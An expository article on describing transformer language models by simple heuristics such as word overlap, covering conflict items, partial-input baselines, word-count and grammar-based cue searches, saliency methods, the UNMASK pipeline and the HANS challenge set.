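# Describing transformer language models by simple heuristics, and the datasets that test such descriptions

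## What it means to describe a language model by a heuristic

A heuristic description of a language model is a short rule that predicts how the model will answer some class of inputs. One example is "if all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, the model will answer that the first implies the second". The model computes its answers with millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody programmed the rule into it. The rule is an observer's approximation, which may predict the model's answers correctly on many inputs and fail on others.

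### How a language model produces an answer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Models split text differently. The Qwen3 models mostly take in a number one digit at a time, while the Olmo 3 models group digits in threes (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again.

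If a question has two possible answers, a researcher can skip the generation and compare their probabilities directly. The log-probability margin is

log p(answer A | prompt) − log p(answer B | prompt),

which is positive when the model favours A. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and computed the margin of "walk" over "drive". Six of the seven favoured walking, which is wrong, since the car has to be there. Their average margins ran from +2.2 to +13.8. With natural logarithms, a margin of +2.2 makes "walk" about nine times as probable as "drive", and +13.8 makes it about a million times as probable. The answer alone would hide that difference. For answers several tokens long, Sasaki and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, which reduces the effect of length.

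Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the network holds a long list of numbers, its activations, and every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ. The attention part, Attn, mainly moves information between token positions. The MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms each position separately, starting from h′_ℓ, the running total after attention has added its share. The activations after the last layer determine the output probabilities. Anyone who holds the model's weights can read these numbers and overwrite them. A user of a chat service sees only text.

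Studies of heuristics use two sorts of model. The older studies mostly use fine-tuned classifiers. Researchers take a pretrained network such as BERT, a transformer from 2018, and train it further on one labelled dataset until it assigns each input one of a few fixed labels. They can then search that dataset for whatever might have led the model to learn a bad rule. Other studies use a general-purpose model such as Qwen3, which has no dedicated dataset for the task. Researchers give it the task in a prompt, usually without knowing which relevant examples were in its training data, and the wording of the prompt can affect the results. Sasaki and colleagues found that accuracy changed with the phrasing of the question and even with the choice between "m" and "meter", although the overall pattern of errors stayed the same.

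### A task, a correct rule and a heuristic

Much of the early work concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The usual labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction (it is false) and neutral (neither). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give this pair:

- Premise: The judge was paid by the actor.
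- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A reader can tell by working out who paid whom. A much cruder procedure, which only checks that every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, gives the same answer. If the two nouns in the premise are swapped, so that it reads "The actor was paid by the judge", the cruder procedure still returns entailment, which is now wrong.

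The correct rule defines the right answer on every input of the task. A heuristic gives the right answer on many inputs but not all. Sasaki and colleagues formalize only the requirement that a heuristic is sometimes wrong. They call a rule f a heuristic, relative to a correct rule g, if f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. A conflict item is a test item on which the two rules give different answers. In their task, which is comparing quantities, "pick the larger number" is a heuristic, and "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" is a conflict item.

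Whether a rule is a heuristic therefore depends on the set of inputs, which has to be specified first. If both quantities in every pair had the same unit, "pick the larger number" would be the correct rule for the task.

Researchers cannot always write down the correct rule. For lengths it is a formula, but for natural language inference it is, in practice, what careful human readers would conclude, and researchers know it only through labels on particular items. Those labels are enough to build conflict items, because each item needs only one right answer, not a general theory of meaning.

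Calling a heuristic a shortcut adds the claim that the model learned it because a surface cue went with the right answer in its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately produced a shortcut by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners, so the network could separate them equally well by location or by shape. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

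### Clever Hans

The best-known case of this kind is Hans, a horse that belonged to the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten. In the early 1900s Hans answered arithmetic questions in public by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right. In *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present did. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when no one did. With blinders on, he was right in 89% of 56 tests when he could still see the questioner and in 6% of 35 when he could not, so discomfort from the blinders does not explain the failures.

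Pfungst traced the cue to the questioner's posture. People bent forward slightly after asking, to watch the hoof, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the count reached the number they expected. Hans began tapping when they bent forward and stopped when their head jerked up. Pfungst then gave the signals deliberately. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

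The rules "stop when the head goes up" and "give the sum" produce the same number of taps whenever the questioner knows the sum and reacts to it, which was the normal situation in von Osten's yard. More exhibitions of the same sort could not have separated the two rules. Asking for 3 + 4 and keeping the head down until 14 is a conflict item, because the rules predict different numbers of taps. The 26 tests of this kind came out the same way and established that Hans responded to the head movement, but not how his brain turned the sight of it into a signal to stop tapping.

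### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on heuristics often conflate three claims: that the data contain a pattern, that a model's answers follow it, and that the model's computation implements it.

A pattern in a dataset can be shown without testing the model suspected of relying on it. One common method is the partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each item. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the hypotheses of SNLI, a set of 570,000 English sentence pairs, and withheld the premises. Although the task is to judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, the model chose the right one of three labels 70% of the time, compared with 91% for the same network given both sentences. The wording of the hypotheses evidently reveals many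 of the labels. However, a partial-input baseline that performs poorly does not show that a dataset is free of such patterns. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that a model given the hypothesis and one further word solved 15% of the "hard" SNLI items on which hypothesis-only models fail.

Testing whether the full model relies on the giveaways requires changing the inputs and checking its answers. Srikanth and Rudinger took 300 SNLI items that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. For five of the six kinds of label change, the full model gave the new correct label on 76% to 90% of items. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so on 42%. Although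 the giveaways were in the data, the full model mostly did not rely on them, except possibly on the items changed from neutral to entailment.

This result counts against assuming that a model uses a shortcut just because one is available, a habit the shortcut literature can encourage. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the researchers behind the star-and-moon experiment, rightly warns against the opposite mistake, the "same strategy assumption", which is to infer a human-like method from human-like performance.

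The third claim is about what happens between input and output, and no collection of answers can establish it. For example, one program for the word-overlap rule could go through the hypothesis and stop at the first word missing from the premise, while another counts all the missing words and checks whether the count is zero. The two programs give the same answer on every possible input but compute it differently. Barez and colleagues make the same point about networks: two models with identical behaviour may run radically different computations, one robust and one brittle. Testing a claim about computation requires intervening on the activations and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. Reading the activations is a weaker test, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places on a separate level between behaviour and mechanism because a network can encode information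 that it never uses. Even interventions leave some doubt. Sasaki and colleagues, who explain quantity comparison by a "bag of heuristics" (many partial rules whose contributions add up), used both behavioural tests and interventions, and still write that their analyses do not uniquely identify the mechanism.

Careful researchers state whether their claims are about a model's behaviour or its internal computation. Li and colleagues say theirs are only about behaviour. McCoy and colleagues built the HANS dataset from sentence pairs like the one about the judge and the actor. In the body of their paper, they write that the models' behaviour is "consistent with" the heuristics, but in the abstract they go further and suggest that the models "have indeed adopted" them.

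### Fifty items out of a thousand

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and the heuristic and the correct rule agree on 950 of them. A model that always follows the heuristic gets those 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so it scores 95%.

A model that follows the correct rule but errs at random on one item in twenty also scores about 95%. Of its roughly 50 errors, 47 or 48 fall among the 950 agreement items and two or three among the conflict items.

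| | 950 agreement items | 50 conflict items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the heuristic exactly | 950 right | 0 right | 95% |
| Follows the correct rule, with 5% slips | about 902 right | about 48 right | 95% |

On the agreement items, a right answer fits both rules and a wrong answer fits neither, so these items measure how often a model makes mistakes but not which rule it follows. Only the last 50 items are evidence of which rule a model follows, and on those one model gets every item wrong while the other gets nearly all of them right.

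Judging a description by how often it predicts the model's answers can be misleading. With the same numbers, the heuristic matches the second model's answers on about 902 agreement items, plus the two or three conflict items where that model erred. It therefore predicts roughly 905 of 1,000 answers correctly, or 90%, even though the model does not follow it at all.

Fifty items are enough to distinguish 0% accuracy from 95%, but intermediate accuracies are harder to tell apart. If a model gets 30 of the 50 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to tell whether the model follows the correct rule slightly more than half the time or about three quarters of the time. The total score doesn't help either, because a model that went from 0 to 10 correct conflict items would gain only one percentage point overall, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

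Real models behave in much this way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same inference dataset. The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on that dataset's ordinary evaluation items. They then tested the models on conflict items for the word-overlap rule, in which the two sentences exchange subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these items ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

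### What such descriptions are for

Heuristic descriptions are useful in practice because they predict failures. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the rate of pneumonia there. Its accuracy at the original hospitals did not reveal this problem, but a buyer who had been told that the classifier relied on the hospital would have known where not to use it.

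The other reason to describe a model by a heuristic is explanation. A complete account of a network's arithmetic would be exact but, for most purposes, unreadable. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of behavioural tests, argues that findings about internal mechanisms are hard to turn into high-level descriptions of behaviour that carry over to new settings. A heuristic is already a high-level description, but it may be no more than a convenience. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) grants that explanations built for the reader's understanding can supply useful rules of thumb for prediction, but cautions that they may have little support in reality.

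A good description is short and accurate, but improving one tends to worsen the other, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also notes. One can always make the word-overlap rule fit a counterexample by adding an exception, for instance for premises that contain "not". After enough exceptions, the rule becomes a list of the model's answers, which is perfectly accurate but can't be used to predict the model's answers to new inputs.

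The description should also state which inputs it covers. The word-overlap rule makes no prediction for a pair whose hypothesis contains a word absent from the premise, so its accuracy means little unless we also know the share of pairs it applies to. A rule that is right 95% of the time on a tenth of the inputs may be more or less useful than one that is right 80% of the time on all of them. If the description is vague about which inputs it covers, a defender of the rule can dismiss every failure as outside its range, and no test could count against it.

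## Finding candidate heuristics and checking that the model uses them

Many known heuristics began as one researcher's hunch about one dataset, as Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) point out in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*. More systematic methods search a dataset for surface cues that correlate with particular labels, or search a trained model for the words that affect its output. Each method finds only certain kinds of cue. Most also don't show whether the model relies on the cues they find, so researchers still have to test each candidate on the model.

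### Withholding part of the input

The quickest check for cues that give away the label is a partial-input baseline, like the hypothesis-only model that scored 70% on SNLI. Poliak and colleagues (2018) argued in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. But they allowed that a model might do well with the hypothesis alone for one fairly innocent reason: general knowledge about the world is enough to settle some hypotheses.

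Many giveaways in SNLI came from how crowd workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given premise and label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers relied on a few habits. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out the genders. The neutral one adds a purpose (she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction contains a "not".

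The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers shown only these hypotheses also predict the labels with high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on another's than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns that differ from those in SNLI.

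A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that a giveaway exists but does not identify it. The method also misses any cue that depends on both parts of the item. For example, a hypothesis-only model cannot reveal the word-overlap rule, because overlap is a relation between the hypothesis and the premise, and the model is not given the premise.

For multiple-choice benchmarks, the equivalent test gives the model the answer choices without the question. One version fine-tunes a small model on the choices to learn any regularities the benchmark's makers left in them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B this way, and it reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two choices per question. The other version prompts a general-purpose model without this training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*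 (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models the choices from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four choices.

Results from prompted models are harder to interpret, because a capable model can apply real knowledge to the choices. Balepur and colleagues examined 180 reasoning traces that models wrote for ARC. Some traces used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models ruled out factually wrong choices, or guessed the missing question and answered it. Among traces that guessed the question, the guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. A model that reconstructs the question and answers it has used much of the knowledge the question was meant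 to test. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in benchmarks, prompts the model for the missing question as well as the answer, then uses a second prompt to compare the guess with the original.

A reasoning trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so changing the item is a more reliable check. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose car engine over refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. This was correct, because the question asked for an example of an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

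### Counting words

Word counts can identify specific cues, where a partial-input baseline only suggests that cues exist. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label, because meaning depends on how words combine. For example, "amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone.

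By this standard, if three labels are equally common, every word should go with each of them a third of the time. For a word that occurs n times, with a share p̂ of those occurrences under a given label, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p₀ is the share expected by chance, 1/3 in SNLI. Suppose a word occurs 1,000 times, 400 of them in contradictions. Then z = (0.400 − 0.333) / √(0.222 / 1,000), or about 4.5. That would be very strong evidence for a word chosen in advance, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words and some will look unusual by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5.0. The word just misses it. If it had the same 40% share over 10,000 occurrences, z would be about 14.

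A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, also gets a z of 4.5, though the formula is unreliable for such small counts. Earlier studies in effect ranked words only by the share of their occurrences that were in contradictions, which would put this word at the top of the list. Those studies needed arbitrary cutoffs to keep rare words out.

Because z grows with n, larger datasets fail the test on more words. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer who draws examples from an unbiased pool with two labels. Whenever a given word appears with the first label, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. An example containing the word then has the second label with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 56% for r = 0.2. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the 56%; it only makes the bias easier to detect. The test also finds words that few people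 would guess, such as "for" and "to", which have the highest z for the neutral label in SNLI.

To test whether models learn these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave fine-tuned classifiers inputs that contained a single word. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. In an SNLI classifier built on ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, the label's probability was higher with the high-z words than with the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The classifier had evidently learned the associations, but one-word inputs are very unnatural, and the researchers acknowledge that the words may have a different effect in real sentences.

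The standard is open to dispute. According to Friedman and colleagues, Jacob Eisenstein argued in 2022 that correlations between words and labels arise naturally in most language tasks and that deciding which ones are harmful takes expertise in the subject. Gardner and colleagues themselves grant that using the word "amazing" makes sense if the aim is just to sort reviews accurately.

### Patterns larger than a word

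Single-word counts miss cues such as "the hypothesis replaces a word with its opposite". Friedman and colleagues find such patterns by fitting a grammar to the dataset. The grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, for building phrases from words and sentences from phrases. For sentence pairs they use a synchronous grammar, which builds both sentences from one tree. The tree lines up words that play the same part, such as "man" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis, and marks words that appear in only one sentence. They fit the grammar to unlabelled pairs, find the most probable tree for each pair and break the trees into fragments. They then rank these by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a fragment is present reduces uncertainty about the label.

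In SNLI, 1,235 training pairs replaced the subject with an opposite, and 91.1% of them were labelled contradiction. Of the 1,411 pairs that added a phrase such as "on vacation", 71.4% were labelled neutral. In IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the grammar picked out the numerical ratings that some reviewers include in their text, a clue to the label that researchers already knew about. It also revealed a less obvious clue, that negative reviews mention the film's length almost three times as often as positive reviews do.

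Friedman and colleagues then checked whether BERT relied on the SNLI patterns. Where the two sentences had opposite verbs, such as "standing" and "sitting", BERT was right on 99.4% of the pairs with the usual label, contradiction, and on 55.6% of the others. This gap suggests that BERT relied on the pattern, but the unusual pairs may be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also edited pairs themselves. In one test, they gave a noun in the hypothesis an adjective opposite to one that described a different noun in the premise. For example, the premise mentioned black dogs and the edited hypothesis mentioned a white ball. The right label was then neutral, but BERT answered contradiction in 71.1% of cases. They counted a case as a failure if any one of several edits to the same pair produced the error, so the rate per edit may be lower.

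The method works best on short, similar sentences. The computation it needs grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so the researchers left out about a fifth of SNLI. One shared tree also fits poorly when the two sentences have very different structures.

A cruder method copes with longer texts. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks used for large language models and trained logistic regression classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature, to predict the right answers. Most of the classifiers used only the words and word pairs in the prompt, and others used measures of readability. A classifier like this can't reason about law or space, so if it beats chance, some items must be answerable from surface cues. Because the benchmarks have different numbers of choices, the researchers used Cohen's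 κ:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

With two equally likely choices, an accuracy of 80% gives κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. κ exceeded 0.2, the researchers' threshold for detectable agreement, on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on two of those nine, which cover corporate lobbying and spatial inference.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested whether 44 language models did better on the items that the classifiers had answered correctly. They found moderate evidence of this for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer, with adjusted p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. The evidence was weaker or absent for the other seven families. They call the findings inconclusive, partly because the predictable items might simply be easier. Settling the matter would require editing the cues, which is awkward here because a classifier with hundreds of small weights has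 no single clear cue to edit.

### Saliency scores and planted shortcuts

Saliency methods score how much each word of an input contributed to a trained model's output. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output would change if the numbers representing a word shifted slightly. Gradient-times-input multiplies that rate by the numbers themselves, and integrated gradients averages the rate along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME masks or deletes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to the results.

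These methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word, another gives it the lowest, and a third gives it a middling score. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

To find out which method to trust, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which they had planted a cue. They took reviews from SST-2, a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, and inserted two nonsense words at random positions. The order of the two words determined the label. In some other reviews they inserted only one of the words and left the label unchanged, so neither word was informative by itself. They confirmed that a classifier trained on these reviews used the cue by testing it on new texts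 containing both words. It scored close to 100%, while a classifier trained on the original reviews scored 50%, which is chance.

A good saliency method should rank the two nonsense words first. Filippova and Ebert (2022) report that, for BERT, the length of the gradient did this with a precision of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for LIME, 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.31 for gradient-times-input.

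This ranking holds only for BERT. Across nine combinations of dataset and planted cue, the gradient's length had a precision of at least 0.87 for BERT, but in an LSTM, an older kind of network, it found only about half of the planted words when the cue was two words long. Gradient-times-input, the worst method for BERT in the SST-2 test, found every planted word in the LSTM when the cue was a single word. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46.

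The test is also easier than real use, because a planted cue determines the label perfectly, which natural cues seldom do. Even a perfect ranking gives only a list of words, and as Bastings and colleagues note, a person would struggle to recognise a rule about overlap or grammar from a dozen highlighted words. Saliency is therefore better suited to suggesting which words to edit than to describing what the model does.

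### UNMASK

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for candidate heuristics and test whether the model relies on them, using language models for the work that researchers used to do by hand. Their main experiment is on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on MNLI, a large set of crowdsourced inference pairs.

GPT-4o first receives 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. For instance, the code for "negation words in the hypothesis" searches the hypothesis for "no", "not", "never" and similar words. Qwen3-32B then checks whether the code matches the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after these checks and the removal of near-duplicates.

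Code is more precise than a verbal description, but the two can differ. Ravuru and Srivastava describe one pattern as contradictory absolute terms in both sentences, but the code for that pattern returns true when exactly one sentence contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere".

Ravuru and Srivastava then tested each pattern's association with the labels on 70% of the pairs and repeated the test on the other 30%. They measured association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For example, one pattern requires "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the pairs with this pattern, 83% are contradictions (odds of about 5 to 1), compared with about a third of the pairs without it (odds of 1 to 2), so the odds ratio is 10. A pattern needed an odds ratio of at least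 1.5 and a statistically significant association in both parts of the data. From the patterns that met these criteria, they kept the ten with the best combined score for odds ratio, precision and coverage (the share of a label's examples that contain the pattern).

An odds ratio of 10 can be based on very few examples. The held-out part contains about 500 contradictions, and the always/never pattern covers 1% of them, or about five. The pattern's precision is 83%, so it appears in about six pairs in total.

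The third step is the first to use the classifiers, and it screens for patterns they rely on. It uses pairs that contain the pattern but do not have the associated label. These are conflict items for the rule "if the pattern is present, answer with that label". A pattern passes if the classifier gives the associated label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers. However, pairs with a negation word may differ from other pairs in other ways that make the classifier answer contradiction.

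The last step therefore edits the pattern out. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the pattern disappears and the relation between the sentences stays the same. In one contradiction about temples in Nepal, it changed a hypothesis with "neither" and "no one knows" into one with "cannot" and "unknown". The Python code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without access to the old label. When a human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits, 45 had kept the right label. For each edited pair, the researchers compute

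Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

They count a pattern as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 0.01 level.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Mean Δp, points | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | used | used |
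| Word overlap above 50% | entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | 188 | used | used |
| Shared words above 40% of all words | entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | 141 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | used | used |
| "Never", "nothing" etc. in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | 152 | used | used |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | used | used |
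| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | 47 | used | not shown |
| "There", "is" etc. in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | 78 | used | not shown |
| "And", "but" etc. in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | 75 | used | not shown |
| "Always", "every" etc. in premise, "never", "no" etc. in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | not shown | not shown |

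Nine of the ten patterns met the criteria for BERT, and six did for RoBERTa. The odds ratios predicted poorly which patterns mattered. Removing shared words had the largest effect, although the odds ratio for that pattern was only 3.5, and the pattern with the highest odds ratio met the criteria for neither classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it.

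The conclusion is right, but the pattern with the odds ratio of 10 is weak evidence for it. Its mean shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shifts of two patterns that count as used by BERT. It failed because 27 edited pairs were too few for a significant result (p = 0.11 for BERT). The researchers calculated that a test of that size would detect an effect as large as the one observed only about a third of the time. They read the result as consistent with the model not using the pattern, but it is equally consistent with the model using it and the test being too small to confirm that. RoBERTa provides better evidence. Removing "no" or "none" from the hypothesis, in pairs with "there" or "is" in the premise, clearly moved BERT (t = −3.1) and left RoBERTa almost unchanged on the same pairs (t = −0.1).

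Three of BERT's nine patterns are versions of word overlap and five concern negation or absolute terms, so BERT has not learned nine separate shortcuts. When several patterns occurred in one pair, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once, as it did with four in the Nepal example. Each shift therefore includes the effect of other cues, and the authors describe it as an upper limit on what that pattern contributes by itself.

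Ravuru and Srivastava also present the rediscovery of the overlap and negation cues as a success for the search. GPT-4o's training data very probably included papers on these cues, so its proposals for MNLI are weak evidence of how well it would do on a dataset nobody has studied. Still, one retraining method that used the patterns raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

### Why removing sentiment words had no effect

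Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same procedure with BERT classifiers for SST-2 and IMDb. It selected ten patterns for each dataset, with average odds ratios of about 5. Most were lists of evaluative words such as "stupid" or "superb". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDb occurred often enough to test by editing. None of these counted as used by the classifiers, and the average shifts were −0.26 percentage points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDb.

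The paper describes this result as expected, because sentiment words are how a review expresses what the task measures, whereas word overlap is logically independent of entailment. That explains why sentiment words correlate with the labels, but not why removing them had almost no effect. If "terrible" is legitimate evidence of a negative review, a good classifier should use it and become less confident when it is removed. An appendix suggests instead that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the words express what the task measures.

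Redundancy in the reviews is a more likely explanation. The edited review has to remain negative, so it must still express dislike in some other way. IMDb reviews average 231 words, which leaves plenty of room for that, so BERT can lose one list of words and still have ample evidence for the same answer. The result shows that BERT does not depend on any of the tested lists when the rest of the review agrees with them. To learn how much weight BERT gives to "terrible", one would have to put the word into otherwise positive reviews.

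The results for toxic comments fit this explanation better than the paper's own. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten selected patterns counted as used when GPT-4o removed them jointly. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults express toxicity much as evaluative words express sentiment, so by the paper's reasoning, removing them should have had no effect either. But a single insult can make a comment toxic, as Bastings and colleagues note, whereas a review's label depends on its overall sentiment, so toxic comments may contain less redundant evidence.

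The result also doesn't show that IMDb is free of shortcuts. None of the ten selected patterns involved numerical ratings, although Friedman and colleagues found high ratings and similar phrases in 486 training reviews, 98.8% of which were positive. Filippova and Ebert report that "7 out of 10" can be enough for a positive prediction even when the rest of the review is negative.

### Preference data and the limits of the method

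Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the search to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and help train it to give responses people prefer. Each item, as they used it, has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words tended to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the mathematics subset, an offer to solve the problem "step by step" was associated with the chosen response (odds ratio 22.7 for the longest version of the phrase). In the Precise_IF subset, none of the 95 candidates survived.

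They describe these findings as known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model here, so the findings concern only the benchmark. Some of the patterns may not be spurious. The highest odds ratio, 161, is for refusals of requests that involve personal information, and refusing is presumably the right response to many such requests.

The paper states two limits of the method. First, a pattern has to fit into a line of code, which rules out cues of topic, style or meaning. Precise_IF, for example, may contain no surface cues, or only cues that such code cannot express. Second, the edits cannot remove a cue without changing something else. Removing shared words also changes a sentence's vocabulary and often its length, and the classifier may be reacting to those changes. One way to check is to make edits of similar size that leave the cue in place, and see whether the probability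 falls as far.

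## Building test sets on which the heuristic fails

Editing a cue out of an existing sentence tends to change its other features too. An alternative is to write new conflict items. A challenge set is a dataset made up largely of conflict items that target one or more named heuristics. The best-known example is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built in 2019 to test whether inference models rely on word overlap.

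### Three nested heuristics

HANS covers three heuristics. Each gives the answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is made from the premise in a certain way.

| Heuristic | Hypothesis consists of | Pair it gets right | Pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | words from the premise, in any order | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
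| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" / "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

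The heuristics are nested. A complete clause is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always consists of words from the premise, so the lexical overlap heuristic applies wherever either of the others does. The reverse does not hold. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it is not a clause there, because it was the senator who danced.

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these heuristics because MNLI, the usual training set, contains few examples that contradict them. They counted the training pairs that meet each heuristic's condition and how many of those are labeled entailment.

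| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Even the 261 contradicting pairs may do little to stop a model from learning the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could get those right by learning a separate rule about negation.

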